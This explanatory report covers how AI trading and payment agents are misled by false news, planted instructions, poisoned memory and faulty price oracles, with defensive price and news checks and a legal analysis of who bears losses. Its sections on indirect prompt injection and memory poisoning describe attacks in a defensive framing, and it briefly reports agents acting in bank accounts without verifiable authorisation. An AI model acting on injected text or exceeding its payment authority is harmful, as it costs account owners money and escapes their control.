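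One kind of change stopped the model from recognising the company in 99% of headlines and reduced the 14-month return by an average of 3.67 percentage points, or $36,700. The other kind reversed the apparent tone of about two-thirds of headlines and reduced the return by an average of 3.18 points. In the worst case, either kind reduced the return by 17.7 points.

One day of bad data could matter this much because the system averaged its news ratings over seven days, and each trade changed how much cash was left for later ones. The effects are partly luck, and altering one day even raised the return by 4.58 points, so the averages are more informative than the worst case. The average effects are still large, and an owner whose system keeps making money has little reason to investigate.

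Not every false report affects a trade. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes an experiment in which 69% of fake items made it into the agent's decision but only 26.7% changed what it did. The 26.7% figure depends heavily on the agent and on how the researchers wrote the fakes, so it is not a general rate.

### Text that the agent mistakes for an instruction

When an outsider plants text in an email or web page and the model takes it as an order from its owner, researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Even the 10.7% success rate cited earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 is high for an agent that can move money, because an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

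1 − 0.893²⁰ ≈ 90%

Trading agents seem to resist planted instructions better than false facts. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, planted instructions changed 14% of decisions, or 16% excluding attacks on tools the agent did not have. *Track or Follow?* (2026) similarly found that planted facts and press releases got stocks onto a trading system's list of signals, but planted instructions did not.

Wang and Saxena attribute the difference to the agent's goal. An instruction to ignore its trading policy conflicts with that goal. A report that a chief executive has resigned is the kind of information the agent is supposed to use, so it can act on the report without breaking a rule. A filter that looks for suspicious commands will also miss the report, because it contains none.

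However, the 14% figure offers little reassurance about payment agents. The trading agent in that test had no tools and could only choose an order, while a payment agent may be able to change a payee or send money. Many of the documents a payment agent reads also contain legitimate requests, such as "please pay within 30 days", so it cannot ignore every request it reads.

### Errors that stay in memory

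A bad input does more damage if the agent saves it. Suppose a forged email gives an agent a new bank account number for a supplier, and the agent copies the number into its records. The supplier's next three invoices are genuine, for $4,000 each, and the agent pays all three into the fraudster's account. Deleting the email after the first payment would not protect the other $8,000, because the agent takes the number from its own records.

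Wang and Saxena reviewed the released code of several published trading agents and found that FinMem, FinAgent, FinRobot and TradingAgents save memories to disk and reuse them without checking what was written. In TradingAgents, false text can end up in the log looking like one of the agent's own past decisions, with a lesson for the future. The resulting losses would look like ordinary bad trades, so the cause would be hard to find.

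*TradeTrap* (2025) tested false news and tampering on past market data. False news cut the ratio of return to worst fall from about 60 to 18 for an agent that adapted its strategy freely. An agent that followed a fixed procedure had steadier returns, even when the researchers combined false news with tampering. It still based decisions on the false stories, so its stability came from the constraints around it, not from recognising that the stories were false.

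### Oracle failures at Compound and Mango Markets

A wrong oracle price can cause borrowers on a blockchain to lose collateral. If the collateral no longer safely covers a loan at the reported price, anyone can liquidate the loan by repaying part of the debt and taking some of the collateral at a discount, which is the liquidator's reward.

Compound is a lending service of this kind. On 26 November 2020 the price of DAI, a token meant to be worth one dollar, rose to $1.30 on Coinbase Pro, the exchange that supplied Compound's prices. People who had borrowed DAI appeared to owe up to 30% more. Liquidators repaid about 85.2 million DAI of these borrowers' debts, according to a compensation proposal on Tally, a voting site for token holders. The Block's *DAI price increase led to a massive $88 million worth of liquidations* reports that Compound's earlier single-day highs for liquidations were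 smaller, such as $6.3 million in July 2020.

At the peak price and with Compound's 8% penalty, a liquidator who repaid one DAI received collateral worth $1.30 × 1.08 = $1.40. If the DAI was really worth $1, the borrower lost 40 cents. The proposal would have refunded only the 8% penalty, about 6.8 million DAI in total. According to slides published by the BIS, an international institution for central banks, the jump appeared only on Coinbase and one other exchange, Uniswap. The slides do not establish whether somebody caused it deliberately.

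In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg took a large position in futures on MNGO, the token of the trading and lending platform Mango Markets. He then bought enough of the thinly traded token to raise its price more than tenfold within an hour. The platform counted his paper profit as collateral. Eisenberg borrowed more than $110 million of other customers' assets against it, according to a complaint that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission filed in January 2023, and the token's price then collapsed. He later returned about $67 million. A jury convicted him of fraud and manipulation in 2024, but a judge overturned the verdict the following year.

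The oracle in this case accurately reported trading prices, but one buyer could move those prices, so they were not a reliable measure of what the collateral would fetch. Averaging prices over time or limiting how much anyone can borrow against a thinly traded token can make such a move more expensive.

### How a wrong price triggered liquidations at Aave

On 10 March 2026 a faulty oracle update at Aave, another lending service, caused liquidations worth about $26 million. The collateral was wstETH, a token that represents ether earning interest, so its value in ether rises slightly each week. Many borrowers pledge wstETH to borrow ordinary ether, and because the two prices move together, they tend to keep only a small safety margin.

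Aave's oracle put a ceiling on the exchange rate between the two, so that nobody could inflate the rate and borrow too much. The ceiling was

stored rate + allowed growth per second × seconds since the stored rate's date

According to *Post-Mortem*, the incident report from Chaos Labs, which ran the oracle, its software tried to raise the stored rate from 1.1572 to 1.2282, the true rate a week earlier. The contract limited each increase to 3%, so the stored rate rose only to 1.1919, but its date still changed to a week earlier as planned. The formula then added one week's growth to a rate that was far too low, producing a ceiling of 1.1939. The true rate of about 1.229 was above that ceiling, so the oracle reported the ceiling instead.

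The reported price of wstETH fell from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77, while ether stayed at $2,062.71. Aave decides whether to allow liquidation by calculating a health factor:

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

Liquidators can act once this ratio drops below 1. For example, a borrower might have 100 wstETH, a debt of 115 ether and an illustrative threshold of 95%.

| | Correct price | Reported price |
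|---|---|---|
| Value of 100 wstETH | $253,476 | $246,277 |
| 95% of that value | $240,802 | $233,963 |
| Debt of 115 ether | $237,212 | $237,212 |
| Health factor | 1.015 | 0.986 |

If a liquidator now repays 50 ether of the debt, worth $103,136, Aave hands over wstETH of the same reported value plus a 1% bonus:

$103,136 ÷ $2,462.77 × 1.01 ≈ 42.3 wstETH

Those tokens are worth about $107,200 at the correct price. The borrower has lost about $4,100. Only about $1,000 of that is the bonus, and the rest comes from Aave selling the collateral too cheaply.

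This happened to 34 accounts. LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), a first-day analysis now available only as a repost, counts 47 liquidations within two minutes and puts the borrowers' losses at about $1.03 million. The oracle kept reporting the wrong price for more than four hours. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed refunding 512.19 ether, roughly equal in value to the borrowers' losses.

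Stale data was part of the cause. Chaos Labs later explained that nobody had updated the stored rate for more than a year, so the correction needed was too large for one step. LlamaRisk (2026), another firm that advises Aave on risk, replied that this was the first update from a newly deployed automated "Risk Agent" and that simulating the update beforehand would have exposed the error. The accounts do not describe the Risk Agent as running on a language model, but the same fault could occur with any software that sets the numbers.

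An AI agent managing the example loan could have done little once the faulty update arrived. If it used the market price, it would have calculated a health factor of 1.015 and detected no problem. If it used Aave's oracle, it would have detected the danger, but liquidations began in the same block of transactions as the update. A larger safety margin would have helped. With a debt of 113 ether instead of 115, the health factor would have stayed just above 1 even at the wrong price.

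## Checking prices and news before an agent acts

A deployer can have ordinary software check each price before an agent acts on it. These checks matter most on a blockchain, where transactions cannot be reversed. News is harder to check because there are no numbers to compare, although some methods help.

### Six checks on a price

Suppose an agent reads a token's price from n feeds at time t. Feed i reports a price pᵢ with a timestamp tᵢ. The checking software then works through these steps, with settings that suit a heavily traded token:

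1. **Authenticate the source.** Verify the digital signature on each report, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the report. Discard reports that fail.
2. **Check the age.** Discard feed i if t − tᵢ > A, where A is the maximum age, such as 60 seconds.
3. **Compare the sources.** Sort the remaining prices and take the middle one, the median m.
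4. **Reject outliers.** Discard feed i if |pᵢ − m| ÷ m > d, where d might be 2%. Stop if fewer than k feeds remain. Otherwise, take the median again.
5. **Limit the step.** Stop if |m − m₀| ÷ m₀ > b, where m₀ is the last accepted price and b might be 10%.
6. **Fall back.** If any step stops the process, take a safe action that the deployer chose in advance.

Acting on an unchecked price can be expensive. An attacker forged a price update for Hydration, a blockchain finance platform, that made a little collateral appear to be worth billions of dollars. The attacker borrowed against it and took about $2.23 million, according to White's *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*.

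The right maximum age, A, depends on the market. At 9:30 on a Monday morning, the last regular-session price of a US share is 65.5 hours old even when the feed is working properly. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) points out that the share's real value can still change while the market is closed. The software needs to know the market's opening hours as well as the price's age. Otherwise, it will either reject every weekend price or need an A so high that it misses a feed that froze on Tuesday afternoon.

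In step 5 the software should stop rather than replace the new price with the largest change it allows. Aave's oracle made that kind of replacement and ended up with a false exchange rate. The bound b should also widen with the time since the last accepted price. Otherwise, a token that really falls by 15% during an outage will keep failing the check even after the outage ends.

### Seven feeds, three of them false

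The median withstands false reports as long as fewer than half of the feeds are faulty, so tolerating f faulty feeds requires at least 2f + 1 feeds in total. The table shows seven feeds for a token worth about $100.

| Situation | Reports, sorted | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 99.70, 99.80, 99.90, 100.00, 100.10, 100.20, 100.30 | $100.00 | $100.00 |
| Three false | 60, 60, 60, 99.70, 99.80, 99.90, 100.00 | $82.77 | $99.70 |
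| Four false | 60, 60, 60, 60, 99.70, 99.80, 99.90 | $77.06 | $60.00 |

If three of the seven price reports are false, the median still lies between the lowest and highest honest reports, whatever the false reports are. At least four of the seven reports are at or below the median, and only three are false, so at least one honest report is at or below it. By the same reasoning, at least one honest report is at or above it.

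Now suppose four of the feeds come from different companies but all take their price from the same exchange. Someone sells enough tokens there to push the price down to $60 for a minute. All four companies report that price accurately, and the median drops to $60.

The outlier check then makes things worse by discarding the three good feeds, which are about 66% above the median. If k is 4, the agent accepts $60, and all the remaining feeds agree. If k is 5, the software stops, but it would also stop if only three feeds were false and the median was right. The 10% step limit catches the $60 price, but an attacker could get past it with a price of $91.

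A better remedy is to count feeds whose data comes from the same origin as one source. If the four feeds count as one, the prices are $60, $99.70, $99.80 and $99.90, and the median is $99.75, halfway between the middle two. The deployer has to find out where each supplier gets its prices, and ask again from time to time because suppliers change their sources.

A thin market can cause the same problem without an attacker. When the Korean exchange Nextrade opened at 8:00 a.m. on 28 July, a single share of the chipmaker SK Hynix traded for 1,272,000 won, the lowest price allowed that day. The price returned to about 1.7 million won within roughly two minutes, but an oracle had already passed the low price to a contract on the crypto derivatives platform Hyperliquid, and the contract fell by about 18%. The fall liquidated 960 accounts, which lost about $17.3 million, according to 董's *一股SK海力士“乌龙单”引发的链上血案*.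 An extra price feed would have helped only if it did not also rely on Nextrade.

When software has only two price sources and they disagree, it can't use a majority to identify the false price, so it should stop. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an oracle for the lending service Nostra instead blended a manipulated quote with a sound one. The resulting price was about 8,306 times the token's real value, and one account borrowed about $3.5 million against that inflated value.

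### Averaging over time

Software can also average a price over time, so that a brief jump has little effect. The time-weighted average price over a window of length T is

P = (p₁Δt₁ + p₂Δt₂ + … + pₖΔtₖ) ÷ T

where each price counts in proportion to Δt, the time for which it lasted. A longer window makes the average harder to manipulate, but also slower to register a real change. The table compares two events for a token that starts at $100: an attacker doubles the price, or the price really falls to $80.

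| Window | Average after one minute at $200 | Time at $200 needed to raise the average by 20% | Average one minute after the real fall to $80 | Time until the average is within 1% of $80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $200.00 | 12 seconds | $80.00 | 58 seconds |
| 5 minutes | $120.00 | 1 minute | $96.00 | 4.8 minutes |
| 30 minutes | $103.33 | 6 minutes | $99.33 | 28.8 minutes |

Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi (2026), in *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles*, work out what an attacker would pay. They consider a common kind of automated exchange, a pool of two assets in which the product of the two amounts stays constant. If the pool holds y₀ dollars, multiplying the token's price by r requires a purchase of y₀(√r − 1) and costs

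y₀ × (√r + 1/√r − 2)

This cost is the difference between what the attacker pays for the tokens and what they are worth elsewhere. In a pool with $1 million on the dollar side, an attacker has to buy about $414,000 of tokens to double the price, at a cost of about $121,000. If nobody else trades first, the attacker can sell the tokens back to the pool and recover almost all of that cost, apart from fees. Over a longer period, other traders will sell into the pool at the inflated price and push the price back down, so the attacker has to buy again to keep it high.

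If other traders fully restore the price once a minute, holding it at $200 for six minutes would cost about $728,000. This figure is rough because Müller and colleagues leave the exact cost of a sustained manipulation to future work. They suggest comparing the cost with the most an attacker could gain. A cost of $728,000 is a poor deterrent if the attacker could then take $5 million from a lending contract.

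They also show that, for small distortions, an average weighted by pool size can cost up to about twice as much to manipulate as a median, because the attacker has to move every pool rather than just half of them by weight. For large distortions, the average can be much weaker than the median, because one extreme price pulls it a long way. If traders keep prices equal across all the pools, the choice between the two makes no difference and only the total money in the pools matters.

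### How Chainlink and Pyth check prices

Chainlink, a large oracle network that supplies prices to Aave, uses many nodes, which are computers run by separate operators. Each node takes the median of prices from several data companies, and the network then takes the median across nodes. Chainlink's *Offchain Reporting* describes how the nodes sign their observations and one node collects them into a report. A quorum of nodes must sign the report before a contract on the blockchain accepts it.

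The protocol described in *Chainlink Off-chain Reporting Protocol* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2021) tolerates faults in fewer than a third of its nodes. The limit is below half because the network cannot wait for every node, and the missing ones may be honest. With 31 nodes, up to 10 can be faulty. A report needs at least 21 observations, so even if 10 are false, the other 11 keep the median within the range of honest values. If too many other nodes also go offline, the network may stop publishing, but it will not publish a report with fewer than 21 observations.

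Chainlink does not send a continuous stream of prices. If p₀ is the price it last published, at time t₀, it publishes a new one when

|p − p₀| ÷ p₀ > ε or t − t₀ > h

The deviation threshold ε limits how far the price can move without an update, and the heartbeat h is the longest normal gap between updates. *Signals and Spoils* (Sevim and Torres, 2026) reports that the main ether feed on Ethereum had a threshold of 0.5% and a heartbeat of one hour in October 2025. On Optimism, a cheaper blockchain, the settings were 0.15% and 20 minutes. Tighter settings require more transactions, and Api3, another oracle supplier, charges more for tighter settings.

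The heartbeat makes the age limit A difficult to choose. A 60-second limit would reject most of the ether feed's prices on a calm day, so an agent using that feed needs a limit of slightly over an hour. For USDC, the heartbeat on Ethereum was 24 hours. If that feed fails just after an update, its last timestamp will look normal until the next day. Comparing the price with a second feed is therefore a better test for failure than checking the timestamp alone.

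Chainlink tells users to check the timestamp, set their own price limits, and pause or switch to another mode if an answer is late. Its contracts contain fields for a minimum and maximum price, but most feeds no longer use them. Chainlink also warns in *Selecting Quality Data Feeds* that some feeds have only one source, and that an exchange that handles most of an asset's trading can become a single point of failure. A deployer who connects an agent to such a feed without adding checks has only part of the protection described above.

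Pyth, another oracle network, lets users choose a signed price and submit it with their transaction. Pyth's *Best Practices* explains that the contract's check covers the signature and fee but not the price's age, so the developer must add an age limit. Even then, a user can pick the most favourable price within the limit. If a token has risen from $100 to $102 in the past minute and the limit is 60 seconds, a user may be able to buy at $100. Pyth suggests setting a short limit or using the first price published after the order.

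Pyth also publishes a confidence interval, such as $50,000 ± $10 for bitcoin, and suggests pausing new activity when the interval is wide relative to the price. Pyth's *Understanding Price Data* describes how the interval is calculated from the spread of publishers' reports, and labels the measure experimental. Because the interval reflects disagreement among publishers, not differences between exchanges, it would be narrow if all the publishers copied the same wrong price.

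When its data is uncertain, an agent can limit the size of its trades instead of stopping altogether. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) recommends that lending services adjust their collateral requirements and borrowing caps to reflect uncertainty. Similarly, a trading agent's order cap could fall from $500 to $100 when its price feeds differ by more than 1%.

### What the networks' records show

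*A Multi-Venue Solana/DeFi Microstructure Data Corpus* (2026) compares 164,002 Pyth prices for bitcoin, ether and solana with prices on OKX, a large crypto exchange. The median Pyth price was two seconds old, but about 21% were at least five seconds old. Older prices tended to be further from the OKX price, although the correlation was modest (about 0.28). An agent that accepted only prices less than five seconds old would have rejected about one in five. That limit may be sensible for a fast trading strategy, but someone who buys a little ether each week would gain almost nothing from it.

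Sevim and Torres looked for signs that Chainlink's nodes share sources. They studied 10 October 2025, the day with the largest volume of crypto liquidations up to then. On the main ether feed on Ethereum, 59.5% of the observations were identical to the last digit. The highest share was 90%, for the wstETH feed on the Base blockchain, but this came from a single update with ten observations.

Identical prices suggest that nodes get their data from the same companies, which may combine prices from many exchanges. The identical observations may also form several smaller groups, so the 59.5% figure does not prove that one source could have moved the median. Still, the 31 nodes are not 31 independent sources, and the protocol's guarantee does not cover an error that honest nodes share.

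### Checking news and documents

The software can check who issued a news report, such as one that a chief executive has resigned, when they issued it, and whether anyone else has independently confirmed it. It cannot take the median of several such reports, as it can with prices. Wang and Saxena urge deployers to corroborate sources, although none of the 15 designs they examined combined corroboration with a check on provenance.

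A company can sign its press releases with a secret key, and an agent's software can verify the signature with a public key from the company's website. This could have exposed the Emulex hoax. It works only if the company signs every release, because otherwise a missing signature isn't suspicious.

Under an open standard called C2PA, photographs, video and other files can carry a signed record of who made them and how they were edited. Many websites strip out this record, so its absence is only weak evidence that a file is fake. Even a complete record does not show that the caption is true, since a genuine photograph of a refinery fire can appear with a false claim about which company owns the refinery.

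An agent also needs to know when a news item was first published. In September 2008 a 2002 article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company reappeared on a newspaper's website without a date. Google News listed it as new, and an investment research firm posted a summary on Bloomberg's terminals. The company's shares fell from about $12 to $3 before trading stopped. The article had been accurate in 2002, but an agent would have needed its original date to know that it was out of date.

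A second report of a story is useful only if someone verified the story independently. The United Airlines story appeared in three places, but all three traced back to one article. With Emulex, a news service had repeated the fake release. Counting outlets would not have helped in either case.

Suppose an agent sees 1,000 alarming headlines, of which 50 are false. It waits ten minutes for a second outlet to confirm each one, and gets confirmation for 855 of the 950 true headlines, or 90%.

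| Second outlet | False headlines it confirms | Share of confirmed headlines that are false |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent acts on everything | – | 5% |
| Mostly rewrites other outlets' stories | 30 of 50 | 3.4% |
| Does its own reporting | 1 of 50 | 0.1% |

Checking headlines against the outlet that copies its stories helps the agent little more than having no outlet to check. Even with the better outlet, the agent fails to act within ten minutes on 95 true headlines.

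An official record can sometimes replace the second outlet. American companies must report a chief executive's departure to the SEC, and software can search those filings. But companies generally have four business days to file, so a news report may be true even if no filing appears on the first morning.

An agent can obey instructions hidden in a document even if the source has been checked. One defence is to have a separate model, with no tools and no access to money, read the document first and fill in fixed fields, such as company, event and date. Ordinary software rejects anything that does not fit, such as an instruction to send money, and the agent that can trade sees only the completed fields. Algithami warns that an attacker could also steer an agent through the descriptions of its tools, so these need similar care.

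This separation does not protect against false facts, such as a fraudster's account number on a forged invoice. For payments, the software should take the account number from the company's supplier list and compare the amount with the original order. If an invoice gives new bank details, someone should confirm them using a phone number already on file, never the one on the invoice.

### Data that passes every check and is still wrong

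A signature proves only that somebody used a key, so a signed statement can still be false. In July 2026 an attacker broke into the systems that supplied prices to the trading platform Ostium and made false prices look valid. The attacker took $23.75 million, according to SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026). In January 2024 someone took over the SEC's account on X and announced that the regulator had approved bitcoin funds. The SEC had not yet approved them, but a check that the post came from its account would have passed.

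Limits on prices can also reject correct ones. When the cryptocurrency LUNA collapsed in May 2022, Chainlink's price feed stopped at about $0.107 while the token traded for around a cent. Customers of Venus, a lending service, deposited cheap LUNA as collateral at the higher price and borrowed against it, which left Venus about $11 million short. Setting the minimum price lower would have avoided this loss but would also let through more false prices.

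### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Checks take time, and a true report may cost the agent money while it waits. Let q be the probability that a report is true, w the extra loss per share from waiting if it is true, and s the loss per share from selling if it is false. Waiting is better on average if

(1 − q) × s > q × w

Suppose an agent loses $30 a share if it sells on a false report, and $5 a share if it waits to check a true one. For an unsourced rumour that is as likely to be false as true, waiting avoids an average loss of $15 a share and costs $2.50, so the agent should wait. If only 5% of such reports are false, waiting avoids $1.50 and costs $4.75, so the agent should sell at once. The deployer can only estimate how likely a report is to be false, but an estimate is enough to set different rules for a signed company release and an anonymous post.

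In a crash, prices move quickly, feeds disagree and the step limit trips, so the software is likely to stop the agent when waiting is most expensive. The best fallback therefore depends on the task.

| Task | Fallback when a price fails the checks | Cost if the price was right |
|---|---|---|
| Buy an asset | Wait | A missed purchase |
| Sell after a steep fall | Hold and alert the owner | A larger loss if the fall continues |
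| Repay a loan to protect collateral | Repay part, assuming the lowest recent price from an authenticated feed | Little, because the repayment was needed |
| Pay a bill in a foreign currency | Wait until shortly before the due date, then ask a person | Possibly a worse exchange rate |

Repaying the loan is the exception because the owner could lose the collateral if the agent does nothing. If the low price turns out to be false, the owner has repaid some debt early and can usually borrow again for a small fee. The software still needs to cap the repayment so that an attacker can't use false prices to drain the agent's cash.

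## Who bears the loss when an agent causes it

When limits, shutdowns and data checks all fail to stop a bad payment, somebody has to bear the loss. Suppose a customer owes a builder $50,000 and tells an AI agent to pay the debt, but the agent sends the money to a different company with a similar name.

A company that receives a mistaken payment normally has no right to keep it, so the customer can claim it back, but this can take a long time. In August 2020 Citibank accidentally sent nearly $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. Some of them refused to return about $500 million, and Citibank did not win its appeal until 2022. If the payee has spent the money and gone bankrupt, the claim is worth little, and the customer will look for somebody else to pay.

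### Five parties who can blame one another

| Party | Its part in the payment | Its defence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Gave the instruction | Named the right builder |
| Deployer | Put the agent to work and gave it access | Could not have foreseen an error inside the model |
| Platform (a bank, broker or wallet service) | Carried out the payment | Received a valid instruction with the right login |
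| Model provider | Supplied the model | Had no say in how others connected it to money |
| Data supplier | Supplied the payee's details | Listed both companies correctly |

One party can fill two of these roles. A bank that offers an agent in its own app is both deployer and platform, and a private customer who connects an agent to an account is usually also the deployer.

Each defence may be partly true. Reed, Austria and colleagues point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that a model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how others will use it. The firm using the model knows the task but may never hear about those weaknesses, sometimes because suppliers keep them confidential. Some risks also appear only when several companies' products run together, so no supplier could have warned about them.

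Contracts can make the problem worse. The law firm Ashfords, in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, warns that each company may describe itself as a limited technical intermediary, so that every contract places responsibility on someone else. Software contracts also commonly cap what the supplier will pay. If the cap is a year's fees, a customer who pays $20 a month for an agent can recover at most $240 of the $50,000.

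A court or regulator may have to decide who is bound by the transaction, who must compensate the person who lost money, and whom a regulator can punish. The answers can differ. After Citigroup's mistyped order in 2022, the bank was bound by the sales that went through and bore the loss itself. Regulators later fined it for weak controls.

### Who is bound by an agent's contract

In the United States, the main rule comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under it, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The Act's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. It leaves the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent" to future programs that act autonomously.

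If the agent had ordered $50,000 of timber from the wrong supplier, the customer would therefore probably have to pay for it. The mistaken payment to the company with a name similar to the builder's is different because the customer has no contract with that company. The Act also leaves most bank transfers to other laws.

The seller's position is weaker if the price was obviously wrong. The leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used a program to trade on it. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the outside prices the exchange relied on, and most orders disappeared. B2C2's program fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. It sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, compared with about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next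 day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 had taken advantage of it. Both sides had traded through software, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew or believed when he wrote the program, because the program could only follow his instructions. He had chosen the price as a safeguard against missing data and hadn't expected anyone to trade at it by mistake. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by reversing the trades. One judge dissented and would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned what had happened would have recognised an obvious mistake.

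The majority's method is hard to apply to an AI agent. Nobody writes down in advance what the agent will do at each price, so the programmer may have had no relevant belief. The trial judge had explicitly left open how the law should treat software that could be said to have a mind of its own.

Reed and colleagues describe a model law from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, that makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The test does not depend on the programmer's state of mind. A seller who accepted $50,000 for $500 of timber would have trouble holding the buyer to that price, whatever kind of software placed the order.

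An AI agent is not a legal agent in the way that an employee or a solicitor acting for a client is. The law firm Clifford Chance notes in *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) that the law of agency applies only if the agent is a legal person. It therefore finds no recognised legal framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent.

### The $50,000 payment in four settings

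The table shows the likely outcome if the payee can't return the money and no outsider tricked the agent. It is a simplification, because courts have decided very few cases on AI agents.

| Where the agent runs | Who probably bears the loss | Best remaining claim |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own app | The bank, unless the customer confirmed the wrong payee | Against the bank's own suppliers |
| A third-party agent with the customer's login | The customer in the US; unsettled in the UK | Against the agent's supplier, up to the contract's cap |
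| A company's treasury | The company | Against the agent's supplier, up to the contract's cap |
| A self-held crypto wallet | The wallet's owner | Against the agent's supplier, if anyone can identify it |

### In the bank's own app

American consumers have a fairly strong case if the bank's own agent picked the wrong payee. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, an "incorrect" transfer counts as an error, which the bank must investigate and put right. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the customer's account in the meantime. However, the Act generally does not cover bank wires, which many people would use to send $50,000.

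The bank's best defence is a confirmation screen. If the app displayed the wrong company's name and the customer tapped "confirm", the bank will argue that it did what the customer asked. The customer can reply that the bank's agent chose that company and presented it as the builder.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, as another page of its website stated. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It said that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers need not check one page against another. Air Canada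 had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement rather than a payment. But a bank that tells a customer "this is your builder" is in much the same position as the airline.

The British rules also favour the customer. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank that fails to carry out an instruction correctly must normally restore the account. The bank is not liable if the customer supplied the wrong account number, although it must still try to recover the money. If the bank's own agent looked up the number, the bank would probably struggle to blame the customer for the error.

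### Through a third-party agent with the customer's login

The position changes sharply if the customer gives a login to another company's agent. American law limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers. If a thief steals the login and takes $50,000, a customer who reports it within two business days of finding out loses at most $50. But transfers by someone to whom the customer gave the login do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions.

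According to the official commentary on the rules, a customer is fully liable if, for example, a family member or co-worker exceeds the permission the customer gave them. If the same reasoning applies to AI agents, a customer who told an agent never to spend more than $500 could have no claim against the bank if the agent sent $50,000. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, has warned that the usual limit on consumers' liability may not apply when agents are involved.

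This reasoning has two gaps. First, the exclusion concerns a "person" who received the login, and software is not a person. A court might treat the company behind the agent as that person, or treat the agent as a tool and the transfer as the customer's own. The customer would probably bear the loss either way. The second, harder case is an outsider who hijacks the agent with a planted instruction. The customer can argue that the attacker made the transfer without authority, because the customer gave the login to the agent and not to the attacker.

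Banks are trying to settle by contract who bears the loss. New terms at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, took effect on 24 November 2026 and cover roughly 70 million online customers, including businesses. Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, reports that an agent's instructions are now "deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". Colliander (2026), in the Swedish business press article *Bankerna*, reports that several other large banks have also tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants.

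Bank terms that put AI agent losses on customers may protect banks less than they appear to. Consumers cannot sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so a contract can't make a hijacker's transfer authorised if the Act treats it as unauthorised. If a customer disputes a transfer as unauthorised, the bank has to prove that the customer authorised it. But where the Act already leaves the customer liable, the new terms remove any doubt, and they matter most for transfers that the Act does not cover. California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

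In a speech on AI and financial stability on 16 November, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that major banks had found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation, or confirmation that the actions matched customers' instructions, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) had reported in October that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo were among the banks hurrying to contain the risks.

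Barr's evidence is limited. Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026) points out that he passed on what banks had told him and gave no count of accounts. He also described attempts, which may not have led to completed transfers. Many of the customers may have wanted the agent there, and a bank that cannot verify permission would not know. This uncertainty makes liability hard to assign, because a bank that cannot distinguish a customer's agent from a thief's cannot tell whether the customer's loss should be $50 or $50,000.

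Barr suggested better authentication, customers' explicit consent to specific actions, and technical limits on agents. These were his personal views, not a Federal Reserve rule.

In Britain, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but not if the customer broke the rules on keeping login details safe, whether deliberately or through gross negligence. Giving a password to an unregulated agent might count as a deliberate or grossly negligent breach.

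A customer can avoid some of this risk by using a payment company that the FCA has authorised to start payments from accounts held at other firms. If the customer did not authorise a payment made this way, the bank refunds the customer first and then claims the money from the payment company if that company was at fault.

Still, it is unclear what "unauthorised" means for an agent with a general budget. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend £100 a month. If the agent spends £60 on the wrong thing, the payment is within the budget the user approved, but the user never approved that particular purchase. The $50,000 payment raises the same question, since the customer approved the amount but not the payee.

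Another British rule requires banks to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. It does not cover ordinary mistakes, such as confusing two similar company names. If a fraudster had sent a forged invoice, the customer would have to argue that deceiving an agent is the same as deceiving its owner. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed, because the rule was written with human victims in mind.

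### In a company's treasury

Companies get much less protection than consumers. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most large business transfers. The company and its bank agree on a security procedure, such as a secret key used to sign each payment order. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the bank can generally treat the order as the company's own, even if nobody at the company approved it.

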